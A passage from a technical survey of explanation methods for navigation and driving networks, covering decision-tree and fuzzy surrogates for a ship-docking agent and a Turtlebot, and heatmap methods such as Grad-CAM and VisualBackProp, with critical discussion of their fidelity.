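Input scores explain one command at a time, but an engineer may want the general rule behind all of them. The engineer can look for it by training a surrogate, a readable model that copies the network's outputs. Hickling and colleagues list decision trees that mimic a network among the three common approaches to explaining reinforcement learning. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's. Gjærum (2023) points out in the doctoral thesis *Machine learning in robotics* that explanations taken from a surrogate are only as valid as this match.

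### How to grow the tree

The yes-or-no tests in a decision tree lead each situation to an end point, called a leaf. In the simplest trees the leaf holds a fixed output. In a linear model tree it holds a weighted sum of the inputs, which suits commands that vary continuously, such as thrust. The method in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021) has five steps:

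1. Sample many situations and record the network's command in each.
2. For every input, try a series of evenly spaced thresholds. Each threshold divides the data in two. Fit a weighted sum to each part by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error.
3. Keep the input $j$ and threshold $t$ with the smallest combined error:

$$\min_{j,\,t}\;\big[L(D_{x_j \le t}) + L(D_{x_j > t})\big], \qquad L(D) = \min_{w,\,c}\sum_{(x,a)\in D}(a - w\cdot x - c)^2$$

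4. Split again wherever this improves the fit most, until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves or the parts contain too little data.
5. Let the tree steer, add data from the runs that end badly, and build a new tree.

The last step is necessary because the tree learns by imitation, so its small errors compound. The team ran ten rounds of it, and the ninth produced the best tree.

Step 3 looks only one split ahead, so it can miss a good split that only becomes possible after a poor one. The team randomly varied the thresholds and the choice of leaf by up to 2% so that repeated builds would produce different trees.

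Even a tiny network may have no exact copy of this kind. The braking unit ReLU(*v* − *d*) bends along the slanted line where speed equals distance. Tests on one input at a time can follow that line only in steps, and every leaf that the line crosses contains some error. A single test on *v* − *d* would copy the unit exactly with two leaves. Gjærum and her co-authors avoided tests that combine inputs because such tests take longer to find and are harder to read.

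### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

Letting the copy steer and then adding data is also the idea behind DAgger, an older imitation learning method. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended it into a method called VIPER, which gives more weight to situations where a mistake is expensive. It needs an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$. With $V(s)$ as the value of the network's own choice, the weight is

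$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

or the loss from the worst available action. In open water almost any action will do and the weight is small, while beside a quay it is large. VIPER draws its training data in proportion to these weights, fits a tree, repeats the process and keeps the tree that tests best.

Bastani and his co-authors proved that a copy that agrees with the network more often can still perform worse than one that agrees less. Their example amounts to a robot in a corridor. The network drives left and earns a large reward by turning through a door near the end. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. One copy always drives left, so it agrees with the network everywhere except at the door and earns nothing. Another earns nearly the full reward by always driving right, although it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

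The second copy is the better controller, but it is useless as an explanation of the network because it gets its reward by following a different rule. The weighting still helps explanation, since it makes the tree more accurate where accuracy matters. However, a high reward does not prove that a surrogate copies the network faithfully.

The weighting also makes trees smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) to match a network's perfect score at the video game Pong, where the inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. Continuous commands are harder to copy with fixed outputs. For a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned about 4% less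 reward than the network.

### The docking ship

The most detailed work on surrogates for a navigation network concerns a perceptron that Rørvik had trained by reinforcement learning to dock a simulated vessel in Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. The network has two hidden layers of 400 units and about 166,000 parameters. Its nine inputs are the vessel's position relative to the berth (two numbers), its heading error, three speeds including the rate of turn, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and a flag for contact. Its five outputs set the force and angle of each of two rotating stern thrusters and the force of a sideways bow thruster.

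The first tree had 681 leaves, each reached after 5 to 15 tests. Over 1,000 runs, its mean error was 8 to 9% of each command's range. The tree steered into an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did.

In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2021), Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues then had the program look for splits in a fixed order: position and heading first, the nearest obstacle next, and speeds last. They left out the contact flag, which matters only in training. They built the trees from runs with 800 starting points and kept 150 others for testing. The table gives the mean errors, with the first study's tree for rough comparison.

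| Command (range) | First study, 681 leaves | Unordered, 467 leaves | Ordered, 100 leaves | Ordered, 312 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern thruster 1, force (170 kN) | 9.3% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Stern thruster 2, force (170 kN) | 8.4% | 5.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Stern thruster 1, angle (180°) | 9.2% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Stern thruster 2, angle (180°) | 7.6% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Bow thruster, force (100 kN) | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

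Every error of the 100-leaf tree was less than half that of the 467-leaf tree. Restricting the search helped because an unrestricted greedy search takes whatever looks best at each step. The restriction also cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds. Each tree covers all five commands, with five formulas in every leaf. In *Model tree methods for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents*, Gjærum, Lekkas and colleagues later found that covering all the commands in one tree was important for capturing how the commands depend on each other.

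### Fidelity by output, path and reward

The size of an error in a single command can overstate or understate its effect on the vessel. A thruster's angle makes no difference while its force is zero, but at 100 kilonewtons, turning the thruster 10 degrees away from straight ahead produces about 17 kilonewtons of sideways force. The team therefore also compared the total forces and the turning moment on the vessel. The tree's curves resembled the network's, but they jumped whenever the vessel crossed from one leaf's region into another's.

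A second test compares the paths the tree and the network steer from the same starting point. In one difficult manoeuvre, the network docked but the 467-leaf tree hit the harbour's edge. The paper's text describes the runs of both ordered trees as complete, but the caption lists them as failures. The paper concludes that the network steers better than any of the trees.

One surrogate can match a controller's outputs more closely than another but reproduce its path less well. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) fitted surrogates to a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Near the starting point, a surrogate fitted only to situations in that region had a typical command error of 5, compared with 103 for one fitted to the whole range. Yet when each surrogate controlled the cart, the local one deviated slightly more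 from the original controller's motion. Adding data from elsewhere to the local surrogate's training set raised its command error to 8 but reduced the deviation in the pole's angle by 86%.

The third measure is reward. In one docking run, the tree and the network both reached the berth by different routes, and the network received a higher reward. The tree's output error was high even though it docked the ship. Path and reward are good tests of whether a tree could pilot the ship, but a tree explains the network's commands only if its own commands match them.

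### Rare disagreements

A tree can have a low mean error and still be far off at the few steps that matter most. Suppose its error is 1% of a command's range in 99 steps out of 100 and 60% in the other. Its mean error is then 1.6%, similar to the 312-leaf tree's. A docking run can last 2,500 steps, so it could contain 25 of these large errors, and all of them might occur beside the quay.

The published figures suggest that the real errors are uneven too. For the angle of the first stern thruster, the 312-leaf tree has a mean error of 2.5 degrees and a standard deviation of 6.9 degrees. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero, the standard deviation would be about 3.1 degrees, so some errors must be much larger than the average. Long uneventful stretches also lower the average error, so the first study stopped counting at step 800, when most ships had berthed.

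Gjærum and colleagues found that their first tree differed most from the network in runs where the network itself failed. They offer several possible reasons, including too little data from those areas and a network that never learned a proper strategy there. Whatever the cause, an accident investigator would be relying on the tree where it was least accurate. The team suggests alerting a human overseer when the two models disagree strongly, which seems sensible because it only requires running them side by side.

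A surrogate can also have faults that the network lacks. Bastani and his co-authors copied a network that played a simplified Pong into a decision tree of 31 nodes, which also played perfectly in tests. A program then checked every permitted starting position and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. The team repaired the tree and proved that it never loses, but the proof doesn't cover the network.

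### What a leaf leaves out

To explain a command, the docking studies take the formula in the current leaf and score each input by

$$I_j = \frac{w_j x_j}{\sum_k |w_k x_k|}$$

where $w_j$ is the input's weight and $x_j$ its value. This is the gradient multiplied by the input, with a baseline of zero for everything. For the ship, that baseline is a vessel at rest at its berth, on a perfect heading and already touching an obstacle.

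An input with the value zero therefore gets a score of zero. For example, suppose a leaf computes a thruster's force as 4 × heading error + 10 × sideways speed + 5. When the heading error is zero and the sideways speed is 1, the force is 15 and sideways speed receives the whole score. But a heading error of 5 degrees would have raised the force to 35, so the lack of heading error was a major reason the force stayed low.

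The formula also leaves out the tests that led to the leaf. Suppose a tree outputs full reverse whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres. The leaf holds a constant, so all its weights are zero and the formula gives no scores, even though the distance to the obstacle was the only reason for the command. Gjærum and her co-authors acknowledge both the missing tests and the lack of explanations for constant leaves. Calculating Shapley values for the whole tree would account for the tests, and with eight inputs this takes only 256 quick evaluations per baseline.

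The choice of zero affects the interpretation of the first study's results. Once the ship had berthed, the scores were higher for the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle than for the ship's position relative to the berth. The team considered this correct because the obstacle inputs were still changing and the position was not. However, the position was then close to zero, so the formula could hardly have given it a high score even if its weights were large.

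*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) compares linear model trees with Kernel SHAP and LIME on the same docking network. The tree's clearest advantage is speed. Once built, the 312-leaf tree needs at most 12 tests and about 40 multiplications to produce its five commands. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) cites the comparison to support the claim that methods that build a new local model for every decision are often too slow for live use.

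How much the extra time matters depends on the settings. Computing exact Shapley values for nine inputs and one baseline would take about 85 million multiplications, or about a tenth of a second on an ordinary computer. With 1,000 baselines, it would take about two minutes. SHAP and LIME take longer, but they query the network itself. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* reports that a tree's scores seemed comparable with SHAP's on another navigation task, which is encouraging but doesn't show that either set of scores is right.

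The later docking work avoids part of the fidelity problem by using the tree only to search for a nearby situation in which the command would differ. The network then supplies the command for that situation, so a poor tree may lead to an unhelpful comparison but not to a false account of what the network would do. The process took 0.036 seconds on average.

### Displays for developers and seafarers

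Gjærum and colleagues designed two displays for the docking tree's scores. The first is for developers, who work in simulation, have time and want detail. It plots every score, input and command over the whole run and shades the gap between the tree's commands and the network's.

A seafarer on a real vessel has to judge quickly whether to intervene, while watching other instruments. The second display therefore draws the thruster commands on a picture of the ship beside a map of the harbour, and reduces the scores to four, for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. Each score is summed over all five commands, ignoring plus and minus signs, so the seafarer can see that the obstacle mattered but not whether it pushed the ship to port or starboard. The description of this display includes no equivalent of the shaded gap, although a seafarer has more need to know when the tree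 and the network disagree. The team had not yet tested either display with users.

### Readable or accurate

The 312-leaf tree has five formulas per leaf and nine numbers per formula, or about 14,000 coefficients in total. The 100-leaf tree has 4,500 and is less accurate on every command. The paper concludes that, since all its trees are too large to grasp as a whole, the choice between them should depend on accuracy alone. A person can still follow one path through a large tree and read the formula at the end, but this explains only a single decision and doesn't provide the general rule that made a surrogate attractive.

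The last small gain in accuracy can require a much larger tree. In Pong, a VIPER tree with 31 nodes was enough to draw with the opponent, and one with 127 nodes earned 20 of the 21 possible points, but a perfect score took 769 nodes.

Building the trees better can ease this conflict. Ordered splitting made the docking trees both smaller and more accurate, so some of the 467 leaves were the result of a poor search, not of the network's complexity. Green and Sheppard (2024) found in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* that pruning a finished tree brought its reward estimates closer to the network's. But if a network follows thousands of different local rules, any short summary must leave most of them out.

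### Fuzzy rules for a Turtlebot

Yin and colleagues use fuzzy rules in place of a tree. A condition such as "the obstacle angle is low" can be partly true, and the surrogate's output is an average of the rules' formulas, weighted by how well each rule applies:

$$\hat u(x) = \sum_n \omega_n(x)\, f_n(x)$$

The output therefore changes smoothly where a linear model tree would jump. For reading, the team replaces each formula with one typical output.

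The researchers applied the method to a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that had to steer towards a target among three obstacles. Its controller is a graph neural network, which represents the robot, target and obstacles as linked points. The method is model-agnostic, so it can also be applied to a perceptron. The researchers condensed the controller's 14 inputs into five features: the distance and angle to the target, the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, and the robot's speed.

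On four obstacle layouts, the surrogate reached an R² of 0.74 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. LIME's weighted sums reached 0.24 to 0.29. The surrogate still left 20 to 26% of the variation unexplained. The team calculated these scores against outputs estimated by kernel regression, a kind of smoothed averaging, so the scores measure agreement with an approximation of the controller.

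The surrogate's output is the absolute difference between the two wheel speeds, so it can explain how sharply the robot turns but not why it turns left or right. It also omits the two obstacles further away, which the controller receives as input.

The rules are short enough to check, and they contradict one of the paper's conclusions. The authors conclude that, as the robot passes an obstacle, a smaller obstacle angle (an obstacle more directly ahead) consistently leads to sharper turning. But when the target is straight ahead, the rules give a turning strength of 0.34 for a low obstacle angle and 0.36 for a medium one. When the target is far to the side, the turning strength is lower for a medium angle than for a high one.

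The framework also uses a large language model to turn rules and scores into prose. In the paper's sample summary of the same manoeuvre, the robot "is primarily reacting to obstacle direction". That sentence was based on scores of 0.074 for obstacle direction and 0.071 for target direction.

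## What do heatmaps show about how a convolutional network steers?

Unlike the docking ship's nine inputs, single pixels have no meaning on their own, so a rule about one of them would be useless to an engineer. Even a small picture of 200 by 66 pixels has 13,200 of them. Researchers therefore draw the scores over the picture as a heatmap, and the viewer has to recognise the objects underneath. The methods for computing the scores differ in how much of the network they use, which affects what a bright patch means.

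### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Feature maps keep the layout of the picture, so activity at the lower left of a map comes from the lower left of the scene. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses this fact in class activation mapping (CAM). The method suits networks that, after their last convolutional layer, only average each feature map down to one number and add up the averages with learned weights. Both steps are sums, so their order doesn't matter. Adding up the maps first, with the same weights, gives a grid showing how much each place contributed to the output.

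Suppose a car's network ends with two feature maps of two rows and three columns. Map *A* responds to parked cars and map *B* to the painted line at the edge of the road:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\3&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The network multiplies the average of *A* by 12 and the average of *B* by −6. The sum is the steering command in degrees, with right as positive: 8 − 6 = 2, a slight right turn. As each map has six cells, one unit of activity is worth 2 degrees in *A* and −1 degree in *B*. The heatmap is therefore

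$$2A - B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&-2\\6&2&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

and its cells add up to the command. The parked car on the left accounts for 8 degrees to the right, and the line on the right takes back 6.

Most networks have further layers between the last feature maps and the output, so there is no single weight per map to read off. To use CAM, engineers would have to rebuild and retrain them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight with an average slope, which a program can compute for any trained network of this kind:

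$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the output, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is its number of cells. In the example the slopes are 2 and −1 everywhere, so Grad-CAM gives the same grid as CAM until the ReLU sets the negative cells to zero. The program then stretches the grid over the picture. The grid for the networks in the paper had only 14 by 14 cells, so one bright cell could cover a distant pedestrian and much of the road. He, Aouf and Song combined the drone's feature maps in a similar way, with SHAP values as the weights.

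### Left, right and straight ahead

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they were explaining labels. A negative cell in the map for "dog" probably belongs to some other object, such as a cat, and can go. In a steering network a negative cell means "left", and deleting it removes half of the explanation. The example's heatmap becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2A - B) = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\6&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

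The map omits the painted line, which cancelled three quarters of the parked car's effect. The map is more misleading for left turns. If the parked car produced activity of only 1 and 1 in the lower row of *A*, the command would be 4 − 6 = −2, a left turn. The map would still highlight only the parked car, which was the one thing opposing the turn.

A second map easily fixes this. Selvaraju and colleagues compute one by reversing the signs of the slopes, to show what counts against a label. For a steering network, it shows what pushed the command to the left, and a display can draw the two maps in different colours.

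Averaging the slopes can also hide a feature map that affects steering. A network should steer right to avoid an obstacle on the left, and left to avoid one on the right. A single feature map that responds to obstacles anywhere can produce both responses if later layers treat its left and right columns differently. If the slopes are +1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right, their average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map no weight even if it alone determines the steering.

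*Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2023) adapts Grad-CAM to networks that estimate an object's position and rotation. It replaces the average of the slopes with the square root of the sum of their squares. For the obstacle map on a grid of two rows and three columns, this would be 2. The obstacle map then contributes to the heatmap again, but the heatmap no longer shows the direction of its effect. Multiplying each cell by its own slope before any averaging would preserve both the location and the direction.

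*Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) applied Grad-CAM to a steering network because gradients can be traced back from a steering command just as they can from a label. The ReLU and the averaging, however, need the changes described above. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) advises against using unaltered classification methods on numerical outputs, because many of them implicitly explain outputs relative to zero. Zero is a natural reference for a label, where it separates yes from no, but for steering it usually means straight ahead. On a long bend, an engineer may instead want to know why the car turned 12 degrees when 10 would have kept it in its lane.

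Grad-CAM has no setting for this, since subtracting 10 from the command leaves every slope unchanged. One can instead subtract a reference scene's feature maps from the current scene's before weighting them. Suppose that a second earlier the parked car's strongest cell was at 2 instead of 3 and everything else was the same, so the command was 0. The difference between the two heatmaps has one nonzero cell, with a value of 2 degrees, where the parked car has come closer. This also keeps the explanation in the units of the command, as the 2021 paper recommends. Those units are lost when heatmaps are rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, as they usually are.

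Each command needs its own heatmap, because the speed and steering commands have different gradients. A network that plans a path of 20 future positions outputs 40 numbers, so someone has to choose which number, or which combination of them, the heatmap should explain.

### Covering part of the picture

Occlusion is the most direct of these methods. A program covers one patch of the picture, for instance with a grey square, runs the network again and records how the command changes, then repeats this for other patches. Each patch's score is the change in degrees, with a sign for its direction, and it reflects the effect of every layer of the network. In the example, covering the parked car so that map *A* falls to zero would change the command from 2 degrees right to 6 degrees left.

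Covering patches one at a time requires one run of the network per patch, or 400 for a grid of 20 by 20, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The network may also react to a grey square over a car as an obstacle, rather than as if the car were absent. If a road has a line on each side and the network can steer by either one, covering just one changes nothing, so both lines score zero.

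Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with occlusion on 2,510 photographs. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that two methods rank the patches in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, CAM 0.208 and an older gradient method 0.168. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the other two. That may be true, but 0.254 is weak agreement. For most photographs, Grad-CAM and occlusion must disagree about a large share of the patches, and the comparison can't show which is wrong.

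In the same paper, a network trained to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search fell to 82% accuracy on a more balanced set. The heatmaps were bright on faces and hair, which led the team to suspect that the network was relying on gender. Two checks supported the suspicion. The team counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they evened out the numbers and retrained the network, its accuracy rose to 90%.

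In another of the paper's experiments, the team altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM map for "dog" still highlighted the dog, although the network now gave "dog" a probability of almost zero. The team presents this as robustness, but the result is more worrying for vehicles than they suggest, because a heatmap could highlight a pedestrian just as clearly when the pedestrian had almost no effect on the car's decision.

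### PilotNet

NVIDIA's PilotNet was the best-known steering network of its time, and its engineers were among the first to test a heatmap on a real car. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that they needed one because a single network from camera to steering wheel has few intermediate outputs to inspect. In a car with separate modules for perception, planning and control, engineers can trace a mistake to its source, such as an object that the perception module missed.

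PilotNet had nine layers: one that normalised the picture, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every unit is connected to all the outputs of the previous layer. Its output was 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn, so the correct output on a straight road was zero. Engineers trained it on pictures from a front camera, each paired with how a human driver steered at that moment. They also added pictures altered to look as if the car had drifted off centre or turned away, each paired with a command to steer back.

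The heatmap method, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe in full, goes backwards through the convolutional layers:

1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest of these maps to the size of the one before it.
3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply it by the next map, and continue until it has the size of the picture. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

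A spot ends up bright only if the network was active there in every layer. The deep maps determine which objects light up, and the shallow ones give them sharp outlines. The method needs no gradients and took 2.0 milliseconds per picture on a laptop graphics chip. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back from layer to layer, took 24.6 milliseconds and produced similar heatmaps.

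Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, applied this method to PilotNet. The heatmaps highlighted lane lines and the bottoms of cars. On a road without lane markings, they highlighted the cars parked along its edge, and in another picture, the grass beside the road. They did not highlight a line across the road at a pedestrian crossing. They did highlight a half-hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the team knew, the training data had never included that kind of vehicle.

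The 2016 paper also includes less favorable cases from two other steering networks, trained on a public set of 210,000 images. In one frame, the left lane line disappeared and the highlight moved to the right one. In a sharp turn, the network's command was wrong by nearly 21 degrees, and the heatmap highlighted only a poor cue. In other frames, the heatmap highlighted cars instead of lane markings. Such heatmaps are useful to engineers looking for weak spots in the training data.

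The team also tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. They marked every pixel whose heatmap value was above a threshold, widened the marked regions by 30 pixels, and shifted only these regions sideways. Across 200 pictures, the median steering command changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

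This is far better evidence than a plausible heatmap, because the team changed the input and measured the steering command. But a program that marked every strong edge, without using PilotNet at all, might have done about as well on this test, because lane lines, kerbs and cars have strong edges, while plain tarmac looks much the same after a shift. The team did not compare the two methods. The 30-pixel margin also meant that a good deal of road was shifted with each object, and a median can hide pictures in which the heatmap was wrong.

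### The layers that the mask leaves out

VisualBackProp builds its mask only from the activity of the convolutional layers, so it ignores PilotNet's last three layers, which turn features into a steering command. If the sign of the final output were reversed, the car would steer the opposite way, but the heatmap would not change. The heatmap would also be the same if the last layers ignored the image. Tests that scramble a network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes are designed to detect this kind of fault.

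The mathematics in the 2016 paper makes the limit explicit. For a pixel with value $\gamma$, the mask is proportional to

$$\gamma \sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

where each $P$ is a path from the pixel to the last convolutional layer and $a_e$ is the activity at each step. The paper's own definition of a pixel's contribution multiplies every step by a further factor, $w_e/(a_e + b_e)$, which contains the network's weight $w_e$ and a constant $b_e$. *VisualBackProp* drops this factor to save time, and argues that the difference is small when the filters are small, but gives no bound on it. Weights can be negative, so a pixel that suppressed a feature may look like one that excited it. Even the full formula stops at the last convolutional layer and measures contributions to features, not to steering.

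One reasonable defence of the method is that training adjusted PilotNet's filters only for steering, so patterns irrelevant to steering should have faded from the deeper layers. The shifting test suggests that this had largely happened. However, Bojarski and colleagues point out that such training does not set a boundary between feature extraction and control. The defence is also weaker for a network with several outputs, because the method produces a single mask for steering, speed and braking.

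### An attention branch on a trained robot network

Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, wanted a heatmap that depended on the chosen action. Their network steered an indoor robot through a furnished room towards a series of intermediate goals. It received the angle and distance to the next goal, along with a picture in which a second network had colour-coded everything as furniture, wall or floor. From these it estimated the future reward of moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot reached the goal in 45 of 50 simulated trials and 8 of 10 real ones. A version that used ordinary colour pictures reached it in 46 simulated trials but only 1 real one.

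After training the policy, the team froze it and attached a new set of layers, the attention branch, to the output of its convolutional layers. They trained the branch to predict which action the policy would choose. The heatmap is the average of the branch's last feature maps. Because the policy is frozen, the robot drives exactly as before.

The average heatmap was bright on the left for left turns and on the right for right turns, while VisualBackProp's maps were brightest near the centre for all three actions. When the team moved the goal 45 degrees to the right without changing the picture, the branch highlighted furniture on the right. They conclude that both obstacles and the direction of movement affect the network's decisions.

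The branch shares the policy's convolutional layers but computes an action from their output separately. It is a surrogate for the rest of the network, and as with the corridor robot's decision trees, it can choose the same action as the policy for different reasons. The branch also receives the angle to the goal. Since a robot usually turns towards its goal, the branch could predict many turns from that angle alone and highlight the matching side of the image, regardless of how the policy used the furniture there.

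The paper's numerical test does not rule this out. The team deleted the brightest regions from the picture step by step and measured how quickly accuracy fell, then did the reverse by inserting them into an empty picture. The branch's heatmaps did better than random regions and better than VisualBackProp. But the team measured the branch's accuracy, with the policy's original choices as the correct answers, so the result shows that the heatmaps explain the branch. Testing whether they explain the robot's decisions would mean feeding the same altered pictures to the original policy and counting how often its action changed. This would have taken almost no extra work because the policy was already on the same computer.

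### Moving the goal inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) went beyond picturing a network's activity and edited it. The network, which another team had trained by reinforcement learning, has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. It sees a small maze from above and moves a mouse one square at a time. During training, the reward was a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

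About halfway through the network, one layer produces 128 feature maps, or channels, of 16 by 16 cells each. The team looked through them and found 11 with a bright spot where the cheese was, which is the same kind of evidence a heatmap gives. To test whether the network used these channels, the team replaced their values with those from another maze and checked which move the network preferred at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

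Over 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% serves as a control, showing that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position but that most of the effect comes from the position. The 40% is harder to interpret, because a new position for the cheese may require the same next move.

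The team then changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, setting one cell of channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not work everywhere, and places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. The team measured success by the typical probability, per step, that the network would take the direct path to the target. In small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the team had not found.

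Some of the edits worked in only one direction, which suggests that a channel does not simply control how strongly the network pursues one goal. Subtracting the difference between the layer's activity with the cheese and without it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding that difference did not make it more likely. Adding a vector for the top right corner drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away.

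In many mazes the mouse was heading for the corner, but a heatmap of channel 55 would show the cheese, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the mouse was heading there. The edits are stronger evidence because they test what the rest of the network does with the bright spot. They also take more work, although the maze made them unusually easy because each cell of a channel corresponds to a fixed place on the floor. In a camera image, the same cell may show a kerb and then a cyclist a moment later.

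### Heatmaps on current driving planners

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, describe how driving networks have moved since PilotNet from one camera and one steering command to planners that combine several cameras, and sometimes lidar, and output a whole path. Some planners propose many paths, score each and follow the one with the best score. Their own planner uses one camera and proposes 50 five-second paths. Explaining why a planner chose one path over another requires a heatmap of the difference between the two paths' scores, as with the simulated aircraft's choice between left, right and straight on.

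Heatmaps are still commonly used as illustrations. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) includes more than 20 figures of Grad-CAM results. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to seven cameras and compares two versions of a driving model. In one scene, only one version's map clearly marks a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left, which the paper suggests "may indicate an additional visual cue". The maps cover only the last of the model's four input frames, so they leave out anything it drew from the earlier three. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) uses such maps as a warning signal instead.

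*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) shows how these maps can mislead. It traces the score of a path back to the camera input in two planners, GTRS and iPad. In GTRS, the way the convolutional layers step across the wide image creates a false bright area in the centre of the map, which can hide the real signal. The car ahead is usually in the centre too, so the error looks convincing. Other features have no particular place to highlight because they concern lighting, weather or the layout of the whole scene, and some depend on the car's own speed rather than the image.

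In iPad, they found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to the rear camera. When they removed the rear camera's picture, the internal features they were monitoring did not change, so the planner had apparently learned to do without it. This is a good use of attribution because no single heatmap of a front view would have revealed the result, and removing the input confirmed it.

To overcome the limits of heatmaps, both teams use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a planner's internal numbers as a list in which only a few entries are active at a time, in the hope that each entry stands for one recognisable thing. Motzkus and Bernhard found an entry in GTRS for yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene it was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. They also found that entries for a car ahead affected the planner's score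 for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. A heatmap that highlighted the car ahead would look sensible, so an engineer could easily miss that the traffic-light score depended partly on the queue.

Gagvani and colleagues tested their entries with edited pictures. When they changed only a green light to red, the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. They then raised the entries that had responded most to such edits, one at a time, to see whether the planner braked. The direction of the effect matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so the response to the picture accounts for about 3% of the variation in braking effect. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement consistent, but it is weak, and it suggests that many entries that look like "red light" or "pedestrian" have little effect on braking.

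The same study measured how much the picture mattered. The team combined each of 9,000 pictures with three route instructions and two records of recent motion. The picture alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the entries, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route and the car's motion. These shares depend on which combinations the team chose, some of which would be odd on a real road, but they give an idea of the picture's overall influence. A rescaled heatmap, like the outlines in the virtual reality display, cannot show this.

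The largest driving models, called vision-language-action models, add a language model between camera and path. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) systematically degraded and altered the pictures. They found that the models depended on some aspects of the picture much more than on others, and that the pattern differed between recorded drives and interactive simulation. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) proposes a check for models that follow instructions such as "turn at the red door". The check compares how often the attribution falls on the landmark when the robot's action is acceptable and when it is not. If the two rates were equal, attribution on the landmark would not help predict whether the action is acceptable.

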